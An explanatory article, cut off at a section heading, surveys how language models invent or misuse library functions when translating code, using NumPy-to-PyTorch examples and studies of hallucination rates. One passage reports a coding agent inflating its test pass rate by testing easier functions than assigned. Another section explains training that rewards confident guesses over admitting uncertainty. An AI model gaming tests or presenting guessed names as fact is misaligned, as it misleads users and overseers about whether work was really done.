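# Nonexistent library functions in AI-translated code, and how to check a translation

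## What a nonexistent function is, and what translating code involves

Code translation means rewriting a working program for another programming language or library so that it gives the same results. Programmers now often use a large language model for this, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text and code and writes text in answer to a request. The translated code tends to look right, but some translations call a function that the new library does not have, and others call a real function that does a different job. A nonexistent function normally stops the program with an error message. A real function that does the wrong job may run without an error message and return a different result. This is called a silent error, and it is much harder to notice.

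### Libraries, functions and names

A function is a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result. Each input goes in through a parameter, which usually has its own name. A program *calls* a function when it uses it. A library is a package of ready-made functions. A program imports a library, usually with one line at the top of the file, and can then call anything inside it. The library's API (application programming interface) is the set of names, parameters and behaviours through which a program uses it. In a translation, the old library or language is the source and the new one is the target. A source function's counterpart is a target function that does the same job, and not every source function has one.

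NumPy is the standard Python library for calculating with arrays, which are grids of numbers in one or more dimensions. Its developers call it "the fundamental package for scientific computing with Python".

PyTorch is a Python library for building and training neural networks. Its arrays are called tensors, and PyTorch's *torch 2.15.0* describes its core as a tensor library like NumPy with strong support for graphics processors.

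One of the two main reasons for converting NumPy code to PyTorch is that PyTorch can use a graphics processor (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once. NumPy cannot. PyTorch's developers say in an official tutorial that GPUs often speed up modern neural networks by 50 times or more. The other reason is that PyTorch computes gradients, which measure how much a result changes when each input changes slightly. Training a neural network requires computing gradients repeatedly. NumPy does not compute these gradients automatically, so the programmer has to work out the derivatives and code them by hand. PyTorch records the operations as it runs them and computes the gradients from that record.

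### One conversion that works and one that fails

Python programmers usually shorten NumPy's name to `np`. The two lines below make five evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and add them up, first in NumPy and then in PyTorch.

```python
# NumPy
x = np.linspace(0.0, 1.0, 5)
total = np.sum(x)

# PyTorch
x = torch.linspace(0.0, 1.0, 5)
total = torch.sum(x)
```

Both versions give 2.5. The translator had only to change `np` to `torch`. The same change fails on the next line of the program:

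```python
# NumPy
y = np.interp(0.3, x, x ** 2)

# PyTorch, wrong
y = torch.interp(0.3, x, x ** 2)
```

`np.interp` does linear interpolation: given some data points, it joins neighbouring points with straight lines and reads off the height at a chosen position. Here the data points are the five numbers and their squares, and the height at 0.3 is 0.1. The PyTorch line returns nothing. Python stops and prints:

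```
AttributeError: module 'torch' has no attribute 'interp'
```

An attribute is anything a program reaches by writing a dot after a name. The function list of PyTorch (2016), last updated on August 20, 2026, includes `linspace`, `sum` and `searchsorted`, but no `interp`. The list does include `lerp`, which also performs linear interpolation, but between two whole tensors according to a weight, without looking up a position among data points.

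People also run into this gap when no language model is involved. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Linear interpolation in pytorch*, a newcomer asked for something like `np.interp` and learned that there was none. The first reply suggested converting the tensors to NumPy arrays, calling `np.interp`, and converting the result back. This workaround runs only on CPUs and breaks the chain of gradients, so it loses GPU support and automatic gradients, the two things people move code to PyTorch for.

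### Four levels of invention

Researchers call a made-up name like this a hallucination. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, define it as "code that would work if imagined functions or arguments existed". (An argument is the value that a call passes to a parameter.) The failed line above fits this definition because it would be correct if PyTorch had an `interp` that behaved like NumPy's. They adapted the definition from a standard textbook on language processing, which defines a hallucination as a response unfaithful to the facts of the world. For code, the relevant facts are the libraries and APIs that exist and any context the user has supplied.

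The invention can sit at four levels, and Python reports them with different errors.

| Level | What is missing | Example | Python's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | The library, at least on this computer | `import numpy_indexed` | `ModuleNotFoundError` |
| Function | A name inside a real library | `torch.interp(0.3, x, y)` | `AttributeError`, or `ImportError` if an import line asks for the name |
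| Parameter | An input that a real function does not have | `torch.linspace(0.0, 1.0, num=5)` | `TypeError` |
| Data type | Support for the kind of value passed in | `torch.sum([1.0, 2.0])` | `TypeError` |

The last two examples would work in NumPy. Its `linspace` takes the number of values as `num`, which PyTorch calls `steps`, and its `sum` accepts an ordinary Python list, while PyTorch's requires a tensor. The general term "hallucinated function" covers the function and parameter levels, where a model writes a function or parameter that the library does not have.

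The package example, from Miranda-Pena and colleagues, shows that "nonexistent" can be ambiguous. `numpy_indexed` is a real package, but the import fails wherever it isn't installed. Another of their examples, `tf.Session`, was an ordinary part of the first version of TensorFlow, Google's neural-network library, but the second version no longer provides it under that name. A function can also be missing because the installed copy of a library is too old. A user in the forum thread *torchvision.transforms.Resize not existing?* got an `AttributeError` for a function that was in the current documentation of torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, and upgrading fixed the problem. Whether a name exists therefore depends on the version of the library. Both libraries in the running example are still releasing new versions. NumPy 2.5.0 came out on June 21, 2026, and PyTorch (2026) announced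 version 2.14 on September 2.

One of these errors doesn't prove that the model invented something, either. Adding a number to a piece of text also raises a `TypeError`, even with no library involved. Miranda-Pena and colleagues read through 600 failures with one of the four errors, 200 from each of three sets of test problems. On two of the sets, they traced about a third of the failures to vague task descriptions, such as a request that did not say what kind of data the function would receive.

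The definition excludes syntax errors. A line with a missing bracket breaks the rules of the programming language, so a reader can spot the error without knowing any library. Miranda-Pena and colleagues compare such an error to a grammatical mistake in a sentence. `torch.interp(0.3, x, y)` is more like a grammatical sentence that is false, and one has to check the call against PyTorch to find the fault.

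Other researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines a code hallucination as any explicit conflict between the code and an established fact, and it counts the user's instructions and the surrounding code as such facts. In one example, the task states that the second term of a number sequence is 3, so a program that sets it to 1 contains a hallucination. Another program follows the stated rule but tries to read a term it has not computed yet. The paper classes this equally wrong program as a mistake in reasoning instead. It also excludes syntax errors. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses an even broader definition. It includes an invented `np.linear_regression`, which everyone would count, but also a bubble sort where the user wanted a merge sort, a call to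 `torch.compile` in a PyTorch version that predates it, and some syntax mistakes. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the study used.

The narrow definition leaves out an error that matters a great deal in translation, which is using a real function that does the wrong thing. PyTorch's `torch.nn.functional.interpolate` resizes things such as images, but its name suggests that it does what `np.interp` does, and someone recommended it in the forum thread about linear interpolation. It takes a grid of values and a new size, and it has no parameter for the positions of the data points, as a poster in another thread, *Numpy.interp vs torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, noticed. A translation that uses it can run without errors and return wrong numbers whenever the data points are unevenly spaced. Checking that every name exists would not catch this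 mistake, because every function in the code is real.

### When a missing name comes to light

In languages such as Java, Rust and C++, a compiler translates the whole program into a form the computer can run before anyone runs it. It also looks up the functions that the code calls, and if one does not exist, the build normally fails. The compiler cannot check every call, however. For example, a Java program can look up a function from a piece of text while it is running.

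Python works differently. It reads the whole file first, so a syntax error anywhere prevents even the first line from running. But it does not look up `torch.interp` until it reaches the line that uses it. Consider this function, which estimates a value at position `t` from data points `x` and `y`:

```python
def value_at(t, x, y, smooth=False):
    if smooth:
        return torch.interp(t, x, y)
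    return y[torch.searchsorted(x, t)]
```

With `smooth` off, the function correctly returns the value at the next data point. The file loads, and every test that leaves `smooth` off will pass. The `AttributeError` appears the first time somebody switches `smooth` on, which could be months later and on someone else's computer. Even then, it may stay hidden if the surrounding code catches all errors and carries on. Invented packages are found sooner, because import lines are usually at the top of a file and run first.

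Static analysis, which checks code for errors without running it, can give Python part of the protection that a compiler provides, but Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that it misses many invented names.

### What the original program provides

In a translation, the original program defines correct behavior, whereas someone who asks a model for new code often has only a rough description and must decide separately what a correct answer would be. If the original still runs, it can serve as a reference implementation, which means the translator can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. The original's recorded output is then the test oracle, the term for whatever supplies the correct answer in a test. Because "correct" here means the same as before, the oracle also preserves the original's bugs.

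The two outputs will seldom match exactly, because by default NumPy stores the numbers from `linspace` in 64 bits and PyTorch stores them in 32, which gives PyTorch about seven reliable digits. A test therefore accepts a small difference, called the tolerance. Two programs are numerically equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs for those inputs agree within the tolerance.

The choice of test inputs matters, as one of the homemade replacements for `np.interp` in the forum thread shows. Its author calls it rudimentary and warns that it behaves differently when positions repeat. On the five squares from the earlier example, it returns 0.1 at position 0.3, just as `np.interp` does. At position 0.1, it returns 0.0625, while `np.interp` returns 0.025. The code never fills in the slope between the first two data points, so it treats that stretch as flat. The author compared the two functions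 on a plot, but the plotted positions are two units apart and the random data points are so close together that usually no plotted position falls within the first stretch. Comparing the functions at a position inside that stretch could have exposed the fault.

Translating code also carries a greater risk of wrong names than writing new code, because the original is full of names from the source library. Copying them often works. A lesson from the Carpentries Incubator's *Using PyTorch for GPU Computing* runs `sqrt`, `exp` and `sin` on a graphics processor under their NumPy names. PyTorch even accepts some NumPy names as aliases for its own functions, such as `concatenate` for `cat` and `arccos` for `acos`. JAX, a comparable library from Google, does have an `interp`, with the same parameters in the same order as NumPy's. These similarities make `torch.interp` a very reasonable guess. A retained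 call is a source-library call that a model leaves in the target code, where it does not exist. Sometimes only the prefix has changed. Human programmers guess at names too. In the thread *PyTorch equivalent of np.interpolate*, someone rewriting NumPy code for PyTorch asked for the counterpart of a function that NumPy itself does not have.

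## How often models invent functions, and why

Researchers have mostly measured inventions in new code that a model writes from a request, so their figures are only a first estimate for translated code. Most of the large studies also count invented packages rather than functions, partly because packages are easier to check. A program can quickly look up a package name in a public list, while checking a function requires the right version of the right library. Invented packages are also a security risk, since an attacker can register the name and wait for people to install the package.

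### Invented packages

The largest count, in *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), used 16 now outdated models from 2023 and early 2024 to generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Half of the questions came from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages. The researchers took package names from the install commands in the output, and also asked each model which packages its code needed. They then looked up the names in PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript packages. Of the 2.23 million packages named, 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open models, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

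Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models in April 2026. GPT-5.4-mini did worst, inventing 5.02% of the packages it mentioned. The rate was 4.80% for DeepSeek V3.2, 4.77% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.09% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The lowest rate is about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's two years earlier. If DeepSeek V3.2 is typical of open models, they have improved a great deal, because its rate is now within the range of the commercial models. The two studies collected names in somewhat different ways, so small differences between the 2024 and 2026 results mean little.

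The share of answers with at least one invented package is more useful to someone about to use a model. In Churilov's figures, this share ranges from 3.85% to 5.88% for Python, or about one answer in 20, and is around 1% or less for JavaScript. Translations from NumPy to PyTorch should contain invented packages less often, because the user has already chosen the library and the model has few other packages to pick. Most of the remaining risk is that the model invents functions inside PyTorch.

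These rates depend on what counts as an invention. Churilov's first versions reported 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because they counted some correct import lines as inventions. In Python, a package's import name can differ from its registry name. For example, a program imports `sklearn`, but the registry lists the package as `scikit-learn`. Fixing this and a few other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The rate on new questions could be higher, because the existing questions have been public since January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. Stronger models have also come out since April.

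### Invented functions

Invented features within real libraries seem to be more common. Miranda-Pena and colleagues, cited above, found nonexistent library features in 8.1% to 40% of answers to tasks that need a library. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) reports invented endpoints, the addresses at which a program calls an online service, in nearly a third of the code that models wrote without help. Most of those models were older open ones, such as Code Llama, so that figure reflects earlier models more than current ones.

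*XREPOTEST* (Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a different task, writing a test for a function from a real software project in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP or Ruby. In the standard setting, the model was given little more than the function itself, while in another it was given the whole file. The researchers sorted the failed tests of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B, by cause. In the standard setting, 48% of the Rust tests and 19% of the Go tests failed because of invented or misused APIs.

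Those rates are too high to apply to a well-known library like PyTorch, because the models often needed names from a project they could not see. One Go test, for example, read a field called `Occurrences`, but the project had only a private field called `occurrences`. The sorting method also raises the rates for Rust and Go, because a test that failed to compile for several reasons was counted as a missing-name failure if a missing name was one of them.

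The effect of showing the whole file is easy to misread. Among the Go failures that involved invented or misused APIs, the share with an invented package fell from 23.2% to 3.9%, and the share with an invented function rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. It looks as if the extra context made models invent more functions. But these are shares of a total that itself shrank, from 18.89% of all Go tests to 14.35%. Multiplying each share by its total gives the rates:

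| Cause of failure | Go tests, function only | Go tests, whole file |
|---|---|---|
| Invented package | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| Invented function | 13.4% | 12.3% |
| Wrong parameters for a real function | 1.0% | 1.5% |

When models saw the whole file, invented functions became slightly rarer, but their share grew because invented packages almost disappeared. The surrounding file usually contains the correct import lines, which a model can copy, but it does not list every function in the imported libraries. The benefit depended on the model and the language. With the whole file, API failures in Go fell from 21.5% to 11.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 but rose from 16.0% to 19.1% for GPT-OSS 120B. Averaged over the three models, API failures rose in Julia and PHP.

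Letting a model run its code helped much more. Le Quang and colleagues gave Claude Code access to the whole project. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that lets a model take actions, and here it could read files, compile, run tests and fix what failed. On a smaller sample of Go functions, 98.4% of the agent's tests passed, compared with 42.6% when the same model answered once without tools. A Go test that calls a missing function does not compile, so nearly all of the agent's finished tests must have been free of invented names.

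This is the best evidence that invented names are becoming rare, but Python would not have given the agent the same protection, because it reports a missing function only when it runs the line that calls it. A passing test also doesn't mean that the agent did the job. In PHP, the agent's pass rate rose from 48.3% to 59.8%, but the share of its tests that called the function they were supposed to test fell from 98.9% to 27.6%. The agent often tested easier functions instead. An agent that translates code could likewise remove an error by dropping the calculation that caused it.

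### Functions that few programs use

A model learns a library's functions largely from programs that call them, and some functions appear in very few programs. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how much this matters. They built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require one particular function from the cloud services of Amazon or Microsoft. For every function, they counted its appearances in The Stack v2, a huge public collection of code for training models. A call counted as valid if its name and arguments fitted a dummy copy of the right function. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the levels are out of date, but the pattern is very clear:

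| Appearances in The Stack v2 | StarCoder2-3B | DeepSeekCoder-33B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 84.39% valid | 90.24% | 93.66% |
| 11 to 100 | 37.33% | 70.00% | 78.67% |
| 10 or fewer | 11.61% | 34.83% | 38.58% |

GPT-4o solved 90.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming exercises, but got most of the rare calls wrong. General programming ability is therefore a poor guide to how a model will handle an obscure function. In translation, `torch.sum` is low risk because it is so widely used, while calls that a code search hardly finds are riskier.

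Supplying documentation raised GPT-4o's valid calls to rare functions from 38.58% to 47.94%. This modest gain depends largely on finding the right page. Jain and colleagues tested the small StarCoder2-3B with prompts that always contained the correct entry. The function's name alone raised valid calls across all tasks from 41.80% to 52.73%, and a list of its parameters raised them to 86.82%. When the search found the right entry only half of the time, rare calls still improved, but valid calls to common functions fell from 84.39% to 67.32% because the wrong page distracted the model from functions it could already call correctly. It therefore makes sense to give a model the exact entry for an unusual function and leave out loosely related pages.

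Michael Pradel, a software engineering researcher at the University of Stuttgart, says in Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages* that hallucinations are much more likely with private code, because models trained on public data have never seen it. A NumPy program that uses a company's own helper library has this problem even if all its NumPy calls are ordinary.

An invented function name can also worsen the code a model writes after it. Jain and colleagues took 171 real programs, cut each one off after a function name, and had models write the rest. When they first replaced that name with an invented one, such as `fetch_item` for `get_item`, the models' continuations were slightly less similar to the original code, by about two to four percentage points.

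### Names that fit the pattern

Names in libraries follow regular patterns, and a model that has learned a pattern can extend it to a function or package that doesn't exist. Churilov's data offer indirect evidence of this. All five models invented the same 104 package names, and these few names account for 42% of all the inventions in the study. Random errors would be unlikely to match this often across five models from four companies. About half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character.

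Churilov suggests two explanations but cannot tell them apart. The models may have read the same tutorials and forum posts, in which people refer to a package by an informal name. Or they may apply the usual rule, that an import name is also a package name, where it doesn't hold. Programs built with Ember, a JavaScript framework, import `@ember/service`, but Ember ships it only as part of the main package. A model that follows the rule will tell the user to install `@ember/service` separately, which doesn't work.

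In examples from Le Quang and colleagues, models called `assert.NotError` in Go, where the testing library has `NoError`, and `len()` in Julia, where the function is `length()`. The second error may have carried over from Python, which does have `len()`. Some invented packages also exist in another language. Spracklen and colleagues found that 8.7% of the Python packages that models invented were real JavaScript packages, compared with only 0.8% for eight other languages combined.

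Not all of the evidence supports this. In the 2024 data, only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, and nearly half were at least six characters away. Most names came from a single model. But spelling is a crude test of whether a name follows a pattern. For example, the invented `np.linear_regression` fits Python's naming style but isn't a misspelling of anything in NumPy.

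Many invented names recur when a model is asked the same question again. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had led to an invented package and asked each one ten more times. The model gave the same false name all ten times in 43% of cases and never gave it again in 39%. Repetition therefore does not prove that a function exists, and Churilov's 104 names show that agreement between models doesn't either. A plausible name can also mislead a model used as a checker. In *Hallucination Inspector* (2026), which concerns moving code from one API to another, a model acting as judge missed eight inventions in each of two sets of translations.

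### Libraries that changed after training

Libraries keep changing after a model's training data end. All 16 models in the study by Spracklen and colleagues invented Python packages more often when the question concerned topics or packages popular in the past year, at a rate about 10% higher on average. A model can also use a function that was in its training data but that the library has since removed. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes earlier research that attributed models' recommendations of outdated functions mainly to old training data. It also describes GitChameleon, a set of 116 Python problems that each require a particular library version. GPT-4o solved only 39.9% of them with ten attempts at each.

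Telling the model about the change does not fully solve this. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes in eight Python libraries, including 44 in NumPy but only one in PyTorch. They asked 11 models whose training data ended before the changes to write a short program using each new or altered function. Every prompt included a description of the change, for example that SciPy, a library of scientific functions, had removed `scipy.histogram` and that programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly.

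With this description alone, about a quarter of the programs ignored the change. Of the programs that adopted it, only 42.55% ran. Adding the function's full documentation reduced the share that ignored the change to about 7%, and 66.36% of the rest ran. Functions that had kept their place in the library but changed in some detail, such as a parameter, caused the most trouble. Even with documentation, only 58.19% of the programs that used them ran. Ashik and colleagues think that the more closely the new call resembles the one the model learned, the more easily the model reverts to the old usage. This explanation is plausible, and it is worrying for translation because the target function often differs from the source function in just such a detail.

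All 11 models are old, and the strongest was GPT-4o mini, so current models probably do better. But the underlying problem remains. *YUL* (2026) tested whether two coding agents specify the latest version of the software they use. For `actions/checkout`, a component of many projects' automated builds, both agents wrote version 4 from memory in all 30 of their runs. The latest release on October 2, 2026 was 7.0.1. The agents rarely made this mistake with Python packages, because they used an install command that looks up the newest version in the registry.

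Models give outdated version numbers for the same reason they invent functions, and the experiment shows how well a lookup works. A lookup can also create a mismatch, because the install command may fetch this month's PyTorch while the model writes its calls from memory of last year's. A translator can avoid this by choosing the version first and giving the model that version's documentation.

### Training that rewards a guess

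A model sometimes writes a false name when it could write that it does not know. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. The paper proves that this leads to some errors even if every sentence in the collection is true.

Their proof turns the model into a judge of true and false statements. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Now show it an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and call the share it misjudges *m*. The rate at which the model itself produces errors is then at least

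2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

The second term is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is usually small after this first stage. When both terms are small, a model that cannot distinguish true statements from false ones must often produce false ones.

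Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are the worst case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Function names are also partly arbitrary. A model can't infer from how linear interpolation works that NumPy has an `interp` and PyTorch does not, so it has to have seen this often enough in training to learn it. Kalai and colleagues did not study code, but their argument fits the results for rare functions on CloudAPIBench.

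A model could still avoid the error by saying "I don't know". The second stage of training is supposed to make answers more reliable, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this response. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Developers who tune their models to score well on these tests end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of the main tests so that it no longer penalizes admitting uncertainty.

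The argument also applies to programming tests, which usually run the code and count it as right or wrong. A model fails such a test whether it answers "PyTorch has no counterpart for this function" or writes `torch.interp`. Pradel makes the same point from experience, saying that models are "rarely trained to say, 'Oh, I don't know'". The argument is still unproven, and nobody in these studies trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see which one invents more functions.

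Churilov's results also suggest that more refusals would not be enough. GPT-5.4-mini declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the questions, which gave it the lowest share of answers with an invented package (2.15%). But when it did name packages, it invented more of them than any other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined only 1.27% of the time and invented the fewest. Five models are too few to prove much, but a model that often declines is not necessarily more accurate when it answers.

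The wording of a request can make a guess even more likely. "Replace `np.interp` with the PyTorch equivalent" implies that one exists, and models often respond as if such a premise were true. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), ten of twelve prompts about nonexistent JavaScript packages each led at least 16 of 17 models to hallucinate. It is safer to ask first whether PyTorch has an equivalent and to check the answer in the documentation.

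## The errors that recur when a library call is translated

A translated library call can go wrong in five main ways, and an invented function is the easiest to notice. The table lists the errors from easiest to hardest to notice, with examples from converting NumPy code to PyTorch.

| Form | NumPy original | Faulty PyTorch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | `np.convolve(a, w)` | `torch.convolve_1d(a, w)` | `AttributeError`, as neither library has this function |
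| Retained call | `x.copy()` | `x.copy()` | `AttributeError`, as tensors have `clone` instead |
| Wrong parameter | `np.std(x, ddof=1)` | `torch.std(x, ddof=1)` | `TypeError`, as PyTorch calls this parameter `correction` |
| Unsuitable function | `np.convolve(a, w)` | `torch.nn.functional.conv1d(...)` | Can run and return wrong numbers |
| Same name, different behaviour | `np.std(x)` | `torch.std(x)` | Runs and returns a different number |

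A function with the same name but different behaviour nearly always runs, and it looks right to a reader because the translated line matches the original.

Some leftover NumPy calls are harder to notice in a translation to PyTorch than leftovers in most other translations, because NumPy is usually installed alongside PyTorch. A line that still begins with `np.` can run on ordinary tensors and return a NumPy array. Some functions, such as `np.std`, immediately raise a `TypeError` when given a tensor. Others work until the tensors are on a GPU or PyTorch is recording gradients for them, so a quick test on a laptop may pass.

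### How often each form occurs

In *Lost in Translation*, Pan, Ibrahimzada and colleagues (2024) were the first to classify the bugs that language models introduce when they translate code. They had seven models translate 1,700 programs among C, C++, Go, Java and Python. GPT-4 did best, translating an average of 47.3% correctly across five collections of programs. Eight people then spent about 630 hours sorting 1,748 bugs from GPT-4's failed translations into 15 categories.

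In one category of error, the model copies names or syntax from the source. For example, a C++ program obtains π by calling `atan2l(0, -1)`, and the Go translation still calls `atan2l`, which does not exist in Go, instead of `math.Atan2`. These errors made up 2.4% of the bugs. In another 3.3%, the model chose a function in the target language that behaves differently from the original. For example, it replaced Java's `substring`, which cuts out part of a text, with Go's `strings.IndexByte`, which finds the position of a character.

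In a further 3.8%, the model replaced a call with its own code, which behaved slightly differently. One Java method returned a list that the rest of the program cannot change, while the Python version returned an ordinary list. The two lists have the same contents, so the difference shows only when other code tries to change the list.

These shares are small partly because the programs hardly used libraries. Most came from two collections of programming-contest problems, and *TransLibEval* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 10.5% and 20.4% of the tasks in these collections depend on a library. Xue and colleagues therefore built a collection in which every task needs one. They started with 53 popular Python libraries, including NumPy, and wrote four short functions for each. Engineers translated these into Java and C++ by hand and dropped 12 on which they could not agree,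 including some that used TensorFlow. This left 200 tasks in three languages, each with five tests.

Seven models translated the tasks in all six directions: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-Max, two sizes of Llama 3, and CodeLlama. The newest dates from January 2025. When asked simply to translate, they passed all the tests on 32.19% of the tasks on average. GPT-4o did best with 42.67%, and its results ranged from 73% for C++ to Python down to 18% for Python to Java. On an older collection without libraries, the models scored above 78% in almost every direction. Their average score on the new tasks was 61% lower in relative terms. The libraries may not explain the whole drop, because the new tasks are also longer, averaging 41 lines compared with about 12.

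Ten people then worked through 4,831 failed translations by GPT-4o and classified every error, sometimes several in one translation. Errors involving libraries made up 79.58% of the total. Xue and colleagues give the finer categories as shares of shares, so one has to multiply to compare them. For example, 50.1% of the library errors concerned functions, and 5.66% of those were calls to a function that does not exist:

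0.7958 × 0.501 × 0.0566 = 0.023

Invented functions were therefore only about 2.3% of all errors. The same calculation gives the other shares:

| Error | Share of all errors | Does the name exist in the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Real but irrelevant function | 22.1% | Yes |
| Retained call | 13.3% | No |
| Wrong parameter or return value | 12.3% | Yes |
| Retained library | 12.2% | No |
| Invalid library | 10.0% | No |
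| Required library left out | 3.0% | Yes |
| Function call left out | 2.3% | Yes |
| Invented function | 2.3% | No |
| Import line left out | 2.2% | Yes |

Real but irrelevant functions caused almost ten times as many errors as invented ones. Looking up names catches none of the errors caused by real functions, because those names exist. Calls retained from the original code outnumbered invented ones by about six to one, so a nonexistent name in a translation usually comes from the original code. The two categories can overlap, however. For example, `torch.interp` is a nonexistent PyTorch function, but it is also a NumPy name with a new prefix.

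The rows about libraries matter less for the running case because it translates between two Python libraries. A retained library might be an `import numpy` line left in a Java program, which cannot happen in the same way when both libraries are in Python. Of the function errors, 55% were irrelevant functions, 33% retained calls, 6% omitted calls and 6% invented functions.

These figures come from one model, released in May 2024, and probably understate silent errors. The analysis included only translations that failed, so it leaves out wrong results that none of the five tests caught. The tasks also take and return only simple values such as numbers and text, so they don't reveal many mistakes in the shape or data type of an array. The analysis has no separate category for functions that have the right name but the wrong behaviour.

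### Six ways of asking for a translation

Xue and colleagues also compared six prompting strategies. The simplest gives the model the code and asks for a translation. Three others have the model first describe the code, as reasoning steps, a short summary or pseudocode (an outline of the program in no particular language), and then use that description to translate it. The remaining two add answers from Stack Overflow. In one, the model reads the whole function and writes a search query. In the other, the query is just the target language and the function's name.

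No method was best in every translation direction. Pseudocode worked best for translations into Python. Pseudocode and the search by name worked best for C++, while the simple request and the search based on the whole function worked best for Java. Xue and colleagues suggest that pseudocode helps because it removes the source library's names, so the model has less to copy. That explanation would fit the large number of retained calls.

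The strategies also led to different mistakes. Summaries produced the highest rate of function errors, especially the use of irrelevant functions, perhaps because a summary describes the code's purpose but not exactly what each call does. Wrong parameters made up 21% of the library errors with reasoning steps, compared with about 15% overall.

The two search strategies led to between 1,000 and 1,400 errors each, fewer than the simple request and the reasoning steps, which led to more than 1,600 each. But a poor search can mislead the model. For a Python web function called `handle_request`, the search by name found Java code for Android phones. Jain and colleagues found the same weakness with documentation, where the wrong page made common calls worse.

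### What newer models get wrong

*ORCA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest newer evidence. Its 1,600 short tasks involve converting code between NumPy and pandas (a library for tables), between PyTorch and TensorFlow, and between pandas and the database system PostgreSQL, but not from NumPy to PyTorch. On a sample of 300 tasks, GPT-5.5 translated 52.67% correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 translated 43.33%. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates are already somewhat out of date.

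A missing counterpart in the target library explains some of the failures, but not most. Li and colleagues measured how often a single target operation can replace a source operation. From pandas to NumPy, this is true of only 42.05% of the operations in the tasks, and GPT-5.5 got 32% of the sampled translations right. From PyTorch to TensorFlow, it is true of 99.22%, yet GPT-5.5 again got 32% right.

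Part of the explanation is that one mistake can fail a whole task, and nearly two-thirds of the tasks in the full collection involve 11 or more operations. If a model translated each call correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 11 calls right in a row only 57% of the time.

Li and colleagues also sorted the failures of both models:

| Failure | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
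| Data or interface mismatch | 58.1% | Wrong shape, data type, column names or kind of container |
| Wrong logic or behaviour | 22.9% | Code that runs but calculates something else |
| Incomplete or invalid code | 19.0% | Missing imports or definitions, functions the target does not have |

Nonexistent functions are only part of the 19.0%. They may be more common in neural-network code, since incomplete or invalid code accounts for 31.9% of the failures in translation between PyTorch and TensorFlow. ORCA's tests compare the shape and data type of arrays, which helps explain why shape and type mismatches are so prominent in its results and barely appear in TransLibEval's.

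More detailed prompts helped only a little. Each model attempted each task with the original prompt, with one that listed the properties to preserve, and with one that gave the exact library versions. Listing the properties raised the success rate by 1.33 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 points for Claude Opus 4.6. Giving the versions fixed 26 failures and caused 26 new ones, so a version number is no substitute for that version's documentation. In 264 of the 600 combinations of model and task, all three attempts failed, and in 240 of those they failed in the same way.

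Asking the model to work out the purpose of the code before translating it helped more. This approach is similar to the description strategies in TransLibEval, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on all 1,600 tasks from 56.92% to 60.92%. Having the model also explain its reasoning about the purpose raised the score to 62.71%, but two weaker models did slightly worse with this longer version than with no description.

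Translation between languages shows a similar shift towards errors of meaning. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, classified 570 failures from 11 systems, from specialised models of 2021 to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stronger models made fewer syntax and runtime errors, and their remaining failures were mostly wrong types, mismatched interfaces and faulty logic. Logic errors made up 27.46% of the total. The true share could be higher, because the study counted each failure only under the problem that would appear first. A program that did not compile was never counted as a logic error, even if its logic was also wrong.

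Retained calls also still occur. *Kaizen* (2026) reports them in programs that models translated from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors, to OpenMP, a general standard for parallel code. The models left in CUDA functions, types and variables that do not exist in OpenMP.

### Wrong parameters and unsuitable functions

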